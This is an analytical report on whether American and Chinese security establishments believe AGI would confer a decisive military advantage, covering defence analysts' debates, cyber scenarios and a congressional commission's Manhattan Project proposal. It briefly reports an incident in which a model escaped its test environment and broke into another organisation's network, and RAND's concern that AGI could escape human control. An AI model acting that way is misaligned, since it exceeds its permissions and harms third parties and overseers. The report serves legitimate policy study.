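# Do national security establishments believe that AGI would give a decisive military advantage?

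## What would it mean for a government to believe that AGI is decisive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability across all domains. Several American companies openly aim to build such systems. Researchers and defence analysts disagree about how the balance of military power would change if one country built them well before the others. Some expect that country to gain a lead that no rival could counter.

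Much of the writing on AI and war also assumes that governments expect AGI to give a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, for example, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take two assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence: that it would give a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that the same assumptions make such a race likely to end in great-power conflict. Whether leaders in Washington and Beijing hold the first assumption is a question of fact, but it needs clarifying before anyone can answer it.

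### The main terms

How much a government commits itself to by believing that AGI is decisive depends on which definition of AGI it uses. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the University of Pennsylvania and RAND (a research organisation that advises the American government), contains each contributor's own definition. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines AGI as AI that does as well as people, or better, at a broad range of tasks. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who wrote a chapter of the first volume, also requires that the system can improve itself without human help. It is easier to believe that AGI in Mueller's sense would upset the balance of power, because his definition already includes some of the capability that would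 upset it.

The word "superintelligence" suggests a finish line, which may mislead. Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that there is no threshold of superintelligence that would make the United States supreme if it got there a week before China. Any advantage would depend on the gap between the two countries' systems.

A decisive advantage is a military lead so large that rivals could neither resist nor deter its holder, which is much more than an edge or "superiority". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the stronger term "decisive strategic advantage" to mean that a state can get the outcomes it wants across all levers of power and stay in that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest note that a holder facing a nuclear-armed rival would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level. Even then, the holder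 might suffer heavy losses in winning. Delaney calls an advantage decisive if the holder has almost no chance of failing, and "overwhelming" if it would also suffer almost no losses.

A first-mover advantage is a benefit from getting a capability first, whether or not that benefit is lasting or decisive. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. That advantage did not make Azerbaijan invulnerable to other powers.

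A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack is meant to stop a strike that leaders think is imminent. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be lawful but merely preventive war usually isn't. A preventive attack on an AI programme could involve missile strikes on data centres, sabotage, a cyberattack on the models or the assassination of researchers.

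### Why the belief matters

Fear of a permanent loss of power is a classic motive for war. In *War and Misperception*, Robert Jervis (1988) argued that states are much more likely to fight because they fear what will happen if they don't than because victory attracts them. Austria and Germany attacked in 1914 largely because their leaders believed that events were moving against them. Japan's leaders in 1941 equated giving up China with giving up national survival, and preferred to risk defeat. Japan had also attacked Russia in 1904 even though its army put the chances of winning at fifty-fifty. Such fears can lead to war even when they are mistaken. Germany's sense that time was running out rested partly on a mistaken faith in the power of the offensive. Mueller makes the same point about AGI, arguing that stability depends less on the technology's actual rate of progress and effects than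 on what decision-makers expect of them. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Alex Weisiger (2025) thinks that people easily overstate the military gains from AGI, and he too concludes that pursuing it will destabilise politics only if leaders accept the stronger claims.

Misperception can also keep the peace. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe states that are insecure but don't know it, and so refrain from wars they might otherwise start. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025) describes this as a trap for people who advise governments, because not telling policymakers about powerful AI sounds crazy, yet explaining it to them thoroughly could give them the belief that makes an attack more likely.

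### Five claims that people run together

"AGI is decisive" can stand for any of five claims, and a person can accept the earlier ones without the later ones.

1. AI matters to armed forces.
2. Leading in AI matters: the state with better AI will have an advantage over its rivals.
3. AGI would bring a first-mover advantage.
4. That advantage would be decisive and lasting.
5. AGI is close enough to justify drastic action now, such as an emergency national programme or an attack on a rival's.

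The second claim is vague because a country could lead in one AI race and trail in another. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, whom the editors of Kreps and colleagues cite, count five separate races between the United States and China. Mueller raises the possibility that China's leaders would be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because they expect China to use it better. Leaders who thought that way would accept the first two claims but give little weight to the third.

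The gap between the third claim and the fourth is the widest, and it is easy to miss. Mitre, a RAND vice president, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI could bring "a significant first-mover advantage" if it suddenly produced a "decisive wonder weapon" (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre 2025). He was describing a possibility, but a listener could conclude that any first-mover advantage would be decisive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) describes a race driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". Without "overwhelming and enduring", that phrase would express only the third claim. Fearon accepts something close to the third claim but rejects the fourth. He thinks that the first armies to exploit AGI might seize or hold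 marginal territory but would still gain only limited leverage over a nuclear-armed state.

The fifth claim depends on timing as well as on power. Miles Brundage, writing in 2025 in the same volume as Fearon, forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. An official with Brundage's timetable and one with Mueller's would want very different things done this year, even if they agreed completely on claim four.

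A defence minister might tell an audience: "Artificial intelligence is changing the character of war. The nation that leads in AI will have the advantage on tomorrow's battlefield, and we intend to lead." The minister makes claim one in the first sentence and claim two in the second, but does not mention AGI and may be thinking of drone software and the supply of spare parts. "Leads" could describe a contest that never ends, "the advantage" could be the kind that better tanks give, and "tomorrow" has no date attached. A minister could give this speech in good faith whether they considered AGI a fantasy or were very worried about it.

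To commit to the remaining claims, the minister would have to say something quite different. The minister would have to say that the first country to build AI that equals human experts in every field will gain from being first (claim three), and that its rivals will then be unable to resist or deter it, even with nuclear weapons, and will not catch up (claim four). The minister would also have to say that this is likely within a few years, so the country must take extraordinary risks now to prevent it (claim five).

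### Who does the believing

The decision-makers are the head of state or government, the ministers in charge of defence and foreign affairs, and the top military command. In the United States, these are the president, the secretary of defense and the most senior officers, while Congress has power over spending and legislation. In China, they are the Communist Party's top leaders and the commission through which they command the armed forces. Their advisers include civil servants, staff officers, intelligence analysts, think-tank researchers and, on AGI, company executives. The term "national security establishment" covers decision-makers, lawmakers and their close advisers, which is convenient but obscures differences between them. For example, Mitre's testimony is evidence of what some senators heard, but not of what they concluded from it.

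Advice also changes before it reaches the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process* describes a committee system in which agencies can effectively veto options that threaten their interests, so the president often sees only the recommendations everyone agreed on.

The American debate over China's first atomic bomb shows the two groups at work. President Kennedy and his top advisers considered bombing strikes and covert paramilitary operations against the Chinese programme, according to declassified documents summarised by the National Security Archive (2001). Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, thought the danger was exaggerated. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) recounts two studies in which he argued that a nuclear China would not significantly alter the military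 balance in Asia, and that the United States had no need to attack in the foreseeable future. Robert Johnson's paper *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964) went to the White House that April. Walt Rostow, who had chaired a meeting on it with officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs and the CIA, described it as "the broad consensus of the group that discussed it". The paper was still only advice, and the decision lay with President Lyndon Johnson.

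Documents are also hard to interpret, because an institution can adopt a view that few of its members hold. *Group belief*, published by Oxford University Press, describes a philosophy department that agrees to call one applicant the most qualified, although every member privately thinks she is merely the one the administration is most likely to approve. Some philosophers would say that the department still believes she is the most qualified. The essay's counterexample is a lightly fictionalised Philip Morris, whose directors all know that smoking is linked to lung cancer but agree on an official position that it is harmless. Most people would call that a lie. On paper the two cases look the same, because in each one a group settles on a statement and defends it.

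Government strategies are often compromises among the people who draft them. The Naval Postgraduate School's *The Problems* describes one solution to disagreement, which is to publish a text that every important participant will approve because it contains little of significance. A critic quoted in the newsletter Statecraft made a similar complaint about the 2025 US National Security Strategy, blaming "least-common-denominator bargaining between its authors". A strategy may therefore include a grand phrase about AI because nobody minded it enough to object. It may also omit a conviction that half the drafters hold strongly, because the other half would have blocked it.

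### How good is the evidence?

Historians have to separate a statesman's "true beliefs from those he merely wants others to believe he holds", as Jervis put it. He added that some leaders start with no well-defined view and develop one to fit what they have already done. This could be true of many officials when the technology is as unfamiliar as AGI.

A sensible way to rank the evidence is by how much a leader would lose or gain by misleading others. International relations scholars have a related idea, the costly signal. Patell and Guest give the example of a government that mobilises troops in a crisis. Because mobilising is expensive, rivals learn something about how far the government will go. By this test, the types of evidence from weakest to strongest are speeches, doctrine, law, confidential surveys and conduct.

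Speeches are weak evidence of what leaders believe, because leaders use them to influence an audience. A president may exaggerate AI's military value to deter a rival, or play it down to calm one. Some of the language also comes from industry. Mueller observes that companies have strong incentives to oversell AGI to attract investment, and that the US government has a relatively small voice by comparison. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a leader who believed that the first state to reach AGI would win everything would have a good reason not to tell other states.

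Doctrine deserves somewhat more weight because armed forces plan by it. The Pentagon draws on the president's National Security Strategy for its own National Defense Strategy, and the Joint Staff uses both for the National Military Strategy, as Barton (2018) explains. Commanders then use all three to decide where scarce resources go, so an office that wants a bigger AI budget will try to get a sentence into one of them. A contributor to the Atlantic Council calls the result the "Christmas ornament" problem, in which drafters add everything to the strategy whether or not it fits. The think tank CNAS (2025) was more critical still, judging that strategies more often justify a president's impulses after the fact. Secrecy also limits what the public can see. During the Cold War the strategy was often a classified directive, according to *U.S. National Security Strategy Lessons Learned* (2021).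 The 1986 law that requires a regular report calls for both a classified and an unclassified version, in the text that Snider reproduces, and foreign governments will also read the public one.

Laws are stronger evidence of what a government believes than doctrine is, because they need a majority and can direct spending. But legislators vote for long bills for many reasons, and a clause about AGI may be there because one member or lobbyist wanted it. Lawmakers also often order studies, perhaps because they haven't made up their minds.

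Respondents to a confidential survey can't use their answers to deter rivals or win funding. Researchers can also ask them directly about claim four, as they could in a 2026 survey of American practitioners. Such surveys are the most precise evidence available, but heads of state don't fill in questionnaires, people already interested in the subject are more likely to reply, and people with no real opinion will still choose an answer.

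Conduct ranks highest as evidence because it demands the most of a government, but it is often the hardest to interpret. Heavy spending on chips and data centres fits claims one, two and three as well as it fits claim four. The spending may reflect industrial policy or lobbying more than any view about war, and the most revealing military programmes are likely to be secret. Governments can also hold a belief with more or less confidence. A cabinet that saw a one in ten chance that AGI would be decisive might reasonably spend heavily on it as insurance, but would be reckless to start a war over it. An outsider could not tell from the budget whether a cabinet held that view or was nearly certain.

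A government's restraint is no easier to interpret. By the time China first tested a nuclear weapon, in October 1964, Lyndon Johnson and his advisers had decided against confronting it. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* gives two reasons: the administration had concluded that the United States could live with a nuclear China, and that a confrontation on the eve of a presidential election might be bad politics. Without the internal record, no one could have told from the decision how much each reason mattered.

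## Why might AGI decide a war, and why do defence analysts disagree?

Officials must learn much of what they know about AGI from outsiders, because private companies are building it. Analysts at think tanks, universities and weapons laboratories have given them conflicting accounts of how it would affect a war. Some expect AGI to produce a new weapon, or a burst of military research, that would leave every rival helpless. Others think that a nuclear-armed rival would remain about as dangerous as it is now.

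### RAND's five problems

Mitre's Senate testimony gives a short version of the case. He drew it from a paper he had written with Joel Predd, a colleague at RAND, and it lists five problems that AGI could create for national security:

1. Wonder weapons: AGI could suddenly give one country a weapon that decides a war.
2. Systemic shifts: AGI could change what makes armed forces strong, and so alter the global balance of power.
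3. Empowered non-experts: AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" to people who want to make dangerous weapons.
4. Artificial entities: AGI could act on its own and escape human control.
5. Instability: the race for AGI could itself bring on a conflict.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts bear most directly on whether one state could gain a decisive advantage. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could match a million programmers from the top 1 percent. Such a system might be so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyberdefences that it made possible a "splendid first cyber strike", his example of a wonder weapon. The phrase adapts a term from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys so much of the enemy's arsenal that the enemy can't retaliate. Mitre's version would stop the enemy from retaliating with a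 cyberattack. He did not say that it would stop the enemy's missiles, although a senator who knew the nuclear term might have assumed so.

A systemic shift would probably take longer. AI could help armies find hidden forces or help those forces hide. It could favour a few precise weapons or many cheap ones, and centralised command or delegation. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) studied these three competitions and a fourth, between cyberattack and cyberdefence, in a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They suggest that American forces look for ways to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command" (telling subordinates the aim and letting them decide how to achieve it). Deception and resilience are at least as useful to the weaker side as to the stronger one, so it isn't obvious from these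 findings that whoever leads in AI would have the advantage.

Some former officials seem to focus mainly on systemic shifts. OpenAI interviewed former secretaries of defense and national security advisers for a paper it published in February 2026. According to Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security*, the paper concludes that AI will affect international security most by changing the foundations of national power, and less through autonomous weapons or cyber operations.

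Mitre's account of systemic shifts also weakens the case for racing to a wonder weapon. He told the senators that, judging by past military innovations, adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. If AGI follows that pattern, the country that reaches it first may not gain the most. In a video released with the testimony, Mitre advised the government to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon and to plan for the possibility that China gets ahead.

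### Decades of weapons research in a few years

*The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes the much bolder claim that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects its owner to have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones. They would invent weapons day and night, and robot factories would mass-produce those weapons. He thinks a century of military progress could take less than a decade.

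Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in unglamorous technologies such as guided munitions, better tank sights and early stealth aircraft.

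If military research went at ten times its normal speed, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the size of the technological gap in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would be worth only five years. For it to be worth 20, research would have to go at 40 times its normal speed. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if AI improves itself so quickly that those months separate roughly human-level systems from vastly better ones.

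The comparison with Iraq has two weaknesses. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's lead was in equipment that factories had already built and crews had already trained on, whereas a research lead at first produces only designs. Aschenbrenner relies on the robot factories to turn those designs into equipment, and he admits nobody knows how much friction would slow things down.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) makes a more careful argument from inside the defence establishment. Generous and Cook work at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Pruet is a guest scientist there. They say dozens of discussions with national security leaders prompted the paper. In their account, defence planners rely on their own side developing weapons at a pace that matches how fast science gives adversaries new options. Generous, Cook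 and Pruet expect AI to speed up the science and weapons development to fall behind.

They support this by comparing recent AI results with what an analyst would have forecast ten or fifteen years ago. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the hardest protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, it would not have matched Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. One AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that better hardware alone would not have delivered until about 2045. An AI search for new materials found nearly 400,000 stable compounds, compared with a previous rate of about 2,500 a year.

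The paper also argues that AI makes it cheaper to try ideas that are unlikely to work. Paying half a dozen mathematicians to come up with one promising new way to break a code might cost a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Each attempt may be much worse than the human one, but that doesn't matter as long as checking the answers is cheap.

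That condition limits the argument, because a computer can check whether an algorithm factors a number but not whether a new torpedo will work at sea. Chemists still have to make the predicted compounds, and engineers have to turn them into armour. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They still think a gap of several months could give a "massive strategic advantage". They also want the national laboratories to get an "AI Factory for Defense Science", so their employer would benefit if officials accepted the argument.

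*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the free world win the AGI race. It argues that the military profession should explain to policymakers why AGI is unlike earlier strategic problems, including nuclear weapons.

### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

A state with AGI could hardly have a decisive advantage over the United States, China or Russia while they could still destroy its cities. Aschenbrenner therefore argues that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrents too. Better sensors could locate mobile missile launchers on land and even the quietest submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile the enemy still managed to launch.

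James Fearon wrote the fullest reply to this line of argument, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" to include superintelligence, so his doubts apply to both. Fearon thinks an attacker would need either a strike that destroyed the enemy's nuclear forces before they could launch, or a nearly perfect defence against what they launched. He considers both unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, road-mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and AGI gives an attacker a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would have about a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100 (0.99 to the power of 100). On average one launcher would survive,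 and it could destroy a city. With only 20 launchers the attacker's chance would rise to about 82 percent, so a small arsenal gives much less protection than a large one. Real failures would not be independent, and the attacker would not know the true odds. Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate them reliably for a plan that nobody can test.

The defender can also make its weapons harder to find. Fearon cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, even for a superintelligent machine. Each decoy adds to the difficulty. A colleague suggested to Fearon that if submarines could be detected anywhere in the oceans, Russia could move missile submarines into Lake Baikal and the United States could put some in Lake Superior.

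Countries could evade a missile shield in similar ways. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's ports. Fearon links Russia's Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly to existing worries about American missile defence. He compares arguments about AGI to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they play. He answers the suggestion that AGI would also detect all smuggled bombs with "That would really be something." He makes one exception, saying he has no remedy if AGI could reliably brainwash a country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear forces.

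Fearon thinks this matters because nuclear weapons changed what military superiority can achieve. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, decided by strength and skill, and war between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue may outbid a stronger opponent. Even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let one nuclear power safely conquer another.

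The weakest part of Fearon's case is timing, because many of his countermeasures take years. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos note that work on the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI created threats faster than that, a deterrent could become vulnerable before its owner repaired it. But Generous and colleagues come close to Fearon's conclusion. They think that by preparing many different means of attack, and constantly inventing more, the United States could probably always retaliate with unacceptable force. They warn that this might start an arms race, a danger Fearon also sees.

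### What slows a leader down

Non-nuclear states can't rely on Fearon's argument, and nuclear powers also fight over things less vital than their survival. For these cases, sceptics point to the ordinary difficulties of war. Weisiger argues that intelligence has limits in a contest because opponents learn to be unpredictable. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception, and if French and British generals had spotted the plan sooner, they might have cut off and encircled the German army. An AGI could have identified Germany's best option, but that option would still have been risky.

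Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Weisiger expects enemies to concentrate on whatever AGI-driven system is hurting them most, so that its owner would have to keep replacing it. The supply of new drones would then matter as much as the intelligence that directs them. He accepts that an army with advanced AI would do very well against one that is unprepared for modern war. He expects smaller gains against an advanced army without AGI, partly because simpler AI already provides much of the speed.

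Fearon adds that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, new units and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. He suspects that the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its defence industry radically more efficient. Its success in doing so would depend on its politics and organisations, and probably less on who got AGI first.

A state that could use AI to persuade its rival's population to surrender would not have to defeat it by force. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 percent of the time, enough to swing some elections. Fearon expects AI propaganda mainly to increase distrust and division. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and thinks people might resist harder if they suspected a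 machine had written it.

The leader's rivals may also catch up. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time, and they point to the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress despite American export controls. They add that a state with a temporary lead would not know how large it was or how long it would last, which should make its leaders less inclined to gamble on it. Miles Brundage expects a short lead for a different reason: AI companies can't yet stop a capable state from stealing their work. Aschenbrenner largely agrees. He thought in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories, and that the United States would lose its lead unless it tightly secured them. The decisive advantage he described therefore depends on more secrecy than he said the laboratories had.

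Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that even for a clear winner of the race to AGI, the benefits of advanced AI would arrive over years, as would the harm from accidents and misuse. A country that lost the race but handled its accidents better could later overtake the winner. Jackson is writing about futures between extreme abundance and catastrophe. The argument has little force in Aschenbrenner's scenario, where the winner disarms its rivals before they can catch up.

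None of the six contributors to the RAND and Perry World House volume argues that the first state to reach AGI would gain a decisive and lasting advantage. Fearon worries most that AGI would help terrorists and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. Brundage fears that competition will lead companies and governments to cut corners on safety. One danger he describes is a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides provoke each other faster than people can intervene.

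Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because governments would have to guess what their rivals can do. She prefers fast progress that everyone can observe, and hopes AGI could help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. Her proposal depends on rivals disclosing enough to be understood, and she admits that a state hoping for a temporary edge might refuse.

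Vaynman and Volpe want governments to stop treating AI as a "superweapon". They compare it to electricity, which improved many existing weapons and civilian products. This range of uses makes AI hard to control by treaty, because inspectors could not verify its military uses without seeing commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military systems visibly distinct from civilian ones. Karl Mueller argues that AGI would lead to war only if it gave leaders a reason to attack and deterrence then failed. He notes that leaders are usually deterred, and sees no reason for AI to change that unless they believe it has made the world much more dangerous.

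### A six-month lead in finding software flaws

Events in 2026 made Mitre's cyber example less hypothetical. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reported that three security specialists, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, warned in March that AI was finding software flaws faster than anyone could fix them. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. It called for a response from the whole of society, according to *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). By July, researchers had found that AI could help at every stage of an attack, according to *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

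For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen tested several models and found that a leading one could break into a real network by itself, from the first scan to taking control. The report also describes an incident in July in which a model discovered new flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, uses these results to argue that the United States needs "cyber overmatch". But it also reports that other countries' models are quickly closing the gap, so an American lead may not last.

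Suppose country A has an AI system that finds exploitable flaws far faster than any human team, and country B will have an equally good system in six months. A believer in decisive advantage would expect A to spend those months searching for flaws in the software behind B's radars, fuel supplies and military communications. A would repair the same flaws in its own systems and secretly gain access to B's. Then, at a time it chose, it would attack everything at once, including the networks that B's hackers would use to respond. It might also wreck the data centres where B is training its rival system, which would lengthen A's lead.

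Some invented numbers show why the advantage might outlast the lead. If A finds 1,000 flaws a month, it has 6,000 by the time B's system is ready six months later. If B's system then finds all of them immediately, but B's engineers can fix only 200 a month, the repairs take another 30 months. A six-month lead would therefore leave some of B's software exposed for three years. The warning from Mandia, Adamski and Stamos concerns this difference between the speed of discovery and the speed of repair.

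A sceptic can use the same numbers. Perhaps only 300 of the 6,000 flaws are in systems that B needs to retaliate, and B could fix those first, in six weeks. B could also disconnect its most important systems from outside networks before its own AI was ready, and Weisiger doubts that AGI could reliably cross such an air gap. Even after finding a flaw, A would have to reach the right machine, learn what it controls and remain undetected until the chosen day.

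Weisiger also points out that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and still did not disable the country. That evidence comes mostly from human hackers, so it is of little use in judging what an AI system could do. But B's defenders would soon have AI to help them. Hulick (2026), in *How big a cybersecurity threat are the latest AI models, really?*, describes the new models as speeding up a contest in which hackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience as part of a strategy for surviving the race for AGI without having to win it, and resilience would also suit a country in B's position.

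Fearon would add that the damage from a cyberattack is usually temporary. A would have to follow it with bombs or an invasion while B's systems were still down, relying on thousands of cyberattacks it had never tested together. B would still have its nuclear weapons. He concedes that if one side could both disable its enemy's military networks and find every intruder in its own networks, its conventional forces could gain a great deal in the short run. That might be enough to settle a fight over Taiwan, for example, even if it could not defeat China or the United States outright.

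A's stock of secret flaws would also start to lose value once B had the same system. Sceptics can take this as evidence that A's advantage would not last, but it could lead A's generals to argue for using that advantage in the fifth month.

### Facts and definitions

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, describe these debates as polarised. Some of the disagreement is about facts that nobody yet knows. Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed up research so much that a lead of a few months would become a huge gap in capability, whereas Vaynman and Volpe expect rivals to arrive almost together. Aschenbrenner also thinks robots will quickly turn designs into weapons, while Fearon and Weisiger think the speed will depend on factories and armies. It is also unclear whether AI will help a country find its rival's nuclear forces more than it helps the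 rival hide them, and whether the rival can adapt in time.

Better evidence could settle some of this disagreement, because analysts can measure how quickly rivals match each new AI model and how long armies take to adopt it. But they can't realistically test a disarming nuclear strike, so that part of the argument will probably remain theoretical.

The two camps also use the same words for different things. Aschenbrenner makes his strongest claims about superintelligence and a lead of a few years in developing it. Vaynman and Volpe are writing about AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work. They could be right that such AI would spread like electricity, even if Aschenbrenner is right about far more capable systems.

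The word "decisive" causes more confusion because analysts define it differently. Aschenbrenner means that the leader could destroy a rival's military power, including its nuclear forces, without heavy losses. For Fearon, an advantage is decisive if it lets a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear power. Mitre's wonder weapon has to do much less. It would disable an enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace and might upset the military balance in particular regions. Fearon could accept that such a weapon might exist and still deny that AGI would be decisive. An official who agreed with both Fearon and Mitre might tell an interviewer that AGI could decide a war over Taiwan but would not let the United States dominate China.

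## What did Congress's advisers recommend, and what did Congress enact?

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress published 32 recommendations on China. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund an AGI programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. When Congress legislated on AGI, in the defence act for fiscal 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up a committee and write a report.

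### The commission

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a small body within the legislative branch. Congress created it in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. According to USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), its task is to study what trade with China means for American national security and to recommend legislation. Party leaders in Congress appoint its 12 members, who in a typical year hold six hearings and publish a report of about 800 pages.

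Two commissioners describe the commission's work in a podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Michael Kuiken, formerly Senator Chuck Schumer's national security adviser, says people in Congress spend their days on "the alligators closest to the boat", while the commission looks for problems further off. Leland Miller, who runs the research firm China Beige Book, says staff commonly tell commissioners when the evidence won't support a claim. Kuiken also credits the commission with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, which targets Chinese biotechnology companies. Congress later put a version of it into the defence act for fiscal 2026, so the commission's proposals sometimes become law.

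### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The AGI proposal was a few sentences long. The commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI and acquiring it. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch the money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give AI equipment and services a "DX rating", the highest priority under the rules that let the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders.

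Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, writes in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip that Nvidia sold and for the chips already in American data centres. The government could also claim electrical transformers, AI models and the services of companies that collect training data. It could not seize private property, but Ball thinks the arrangement would come close to a command economy for anything to do with AI. He imagines it costing hundreds of billions of dollars over a few years.

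The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". It added that they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", presumably meaning "surpass", the word used in a later paper by its staff. The first part of the definition describes AGI, but the second sets a higher standard, because AI that beat the best human at every task would be close to superintelligence. Anyone running the programme would need to know which of the two Congress was paying for. The difference also affects the military argument, because Aschenbrenner and others who expect a decisive advantage mostly expect it from superintelligence.

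Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the programme in a Reuters interview carried by ThePrint. He said that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He suggested that faster permits for data centres might be one way for government and industry to work together. Palantir sells AI software to the American armed forces, so it might well have gained from the programme.

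Kuiken told Axios early in 2025 that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners. He considered it critical for the United States to be the "first mover". He expected companies to do the work under contract, as they had for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was more worried that the United States would be complacent while China surged ahead.

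These statements support the idea of a first-mover advantage, but none of the three advisers, Helberg, Kuiken and Schriver, claimed that it would be decisive and lasting. Helberg's remark about the balance of power would also apply to railways or machine guns. Kuiken's preference for American over Chinese control makes sense even if AGI would bring only a moderate military edge. Yet they wanted an emergency programme with priority over ordinary defence orders, which is easier to justify if the winner of the race gains an overwhelming lead. Perhaps they believed the winner would gain such a lead but didn't say so. They may also have chosen the Manhattan Project as their model because everyone in Congress has heard of it. It is a less encouraging precedent than it sounds, since the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years.

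### How good was the evidence of a Chinese race?

Ball thought the proposal read as if someone had inserted it into the 2024 report. He noted that a whole chapter covered technological competition, including AI, but did not explain why the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The military uses of AI that the commission discussed, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, probably would not need huge general-purpose models. Ball suspected that some commissioners proposed the idea to see how people would react.

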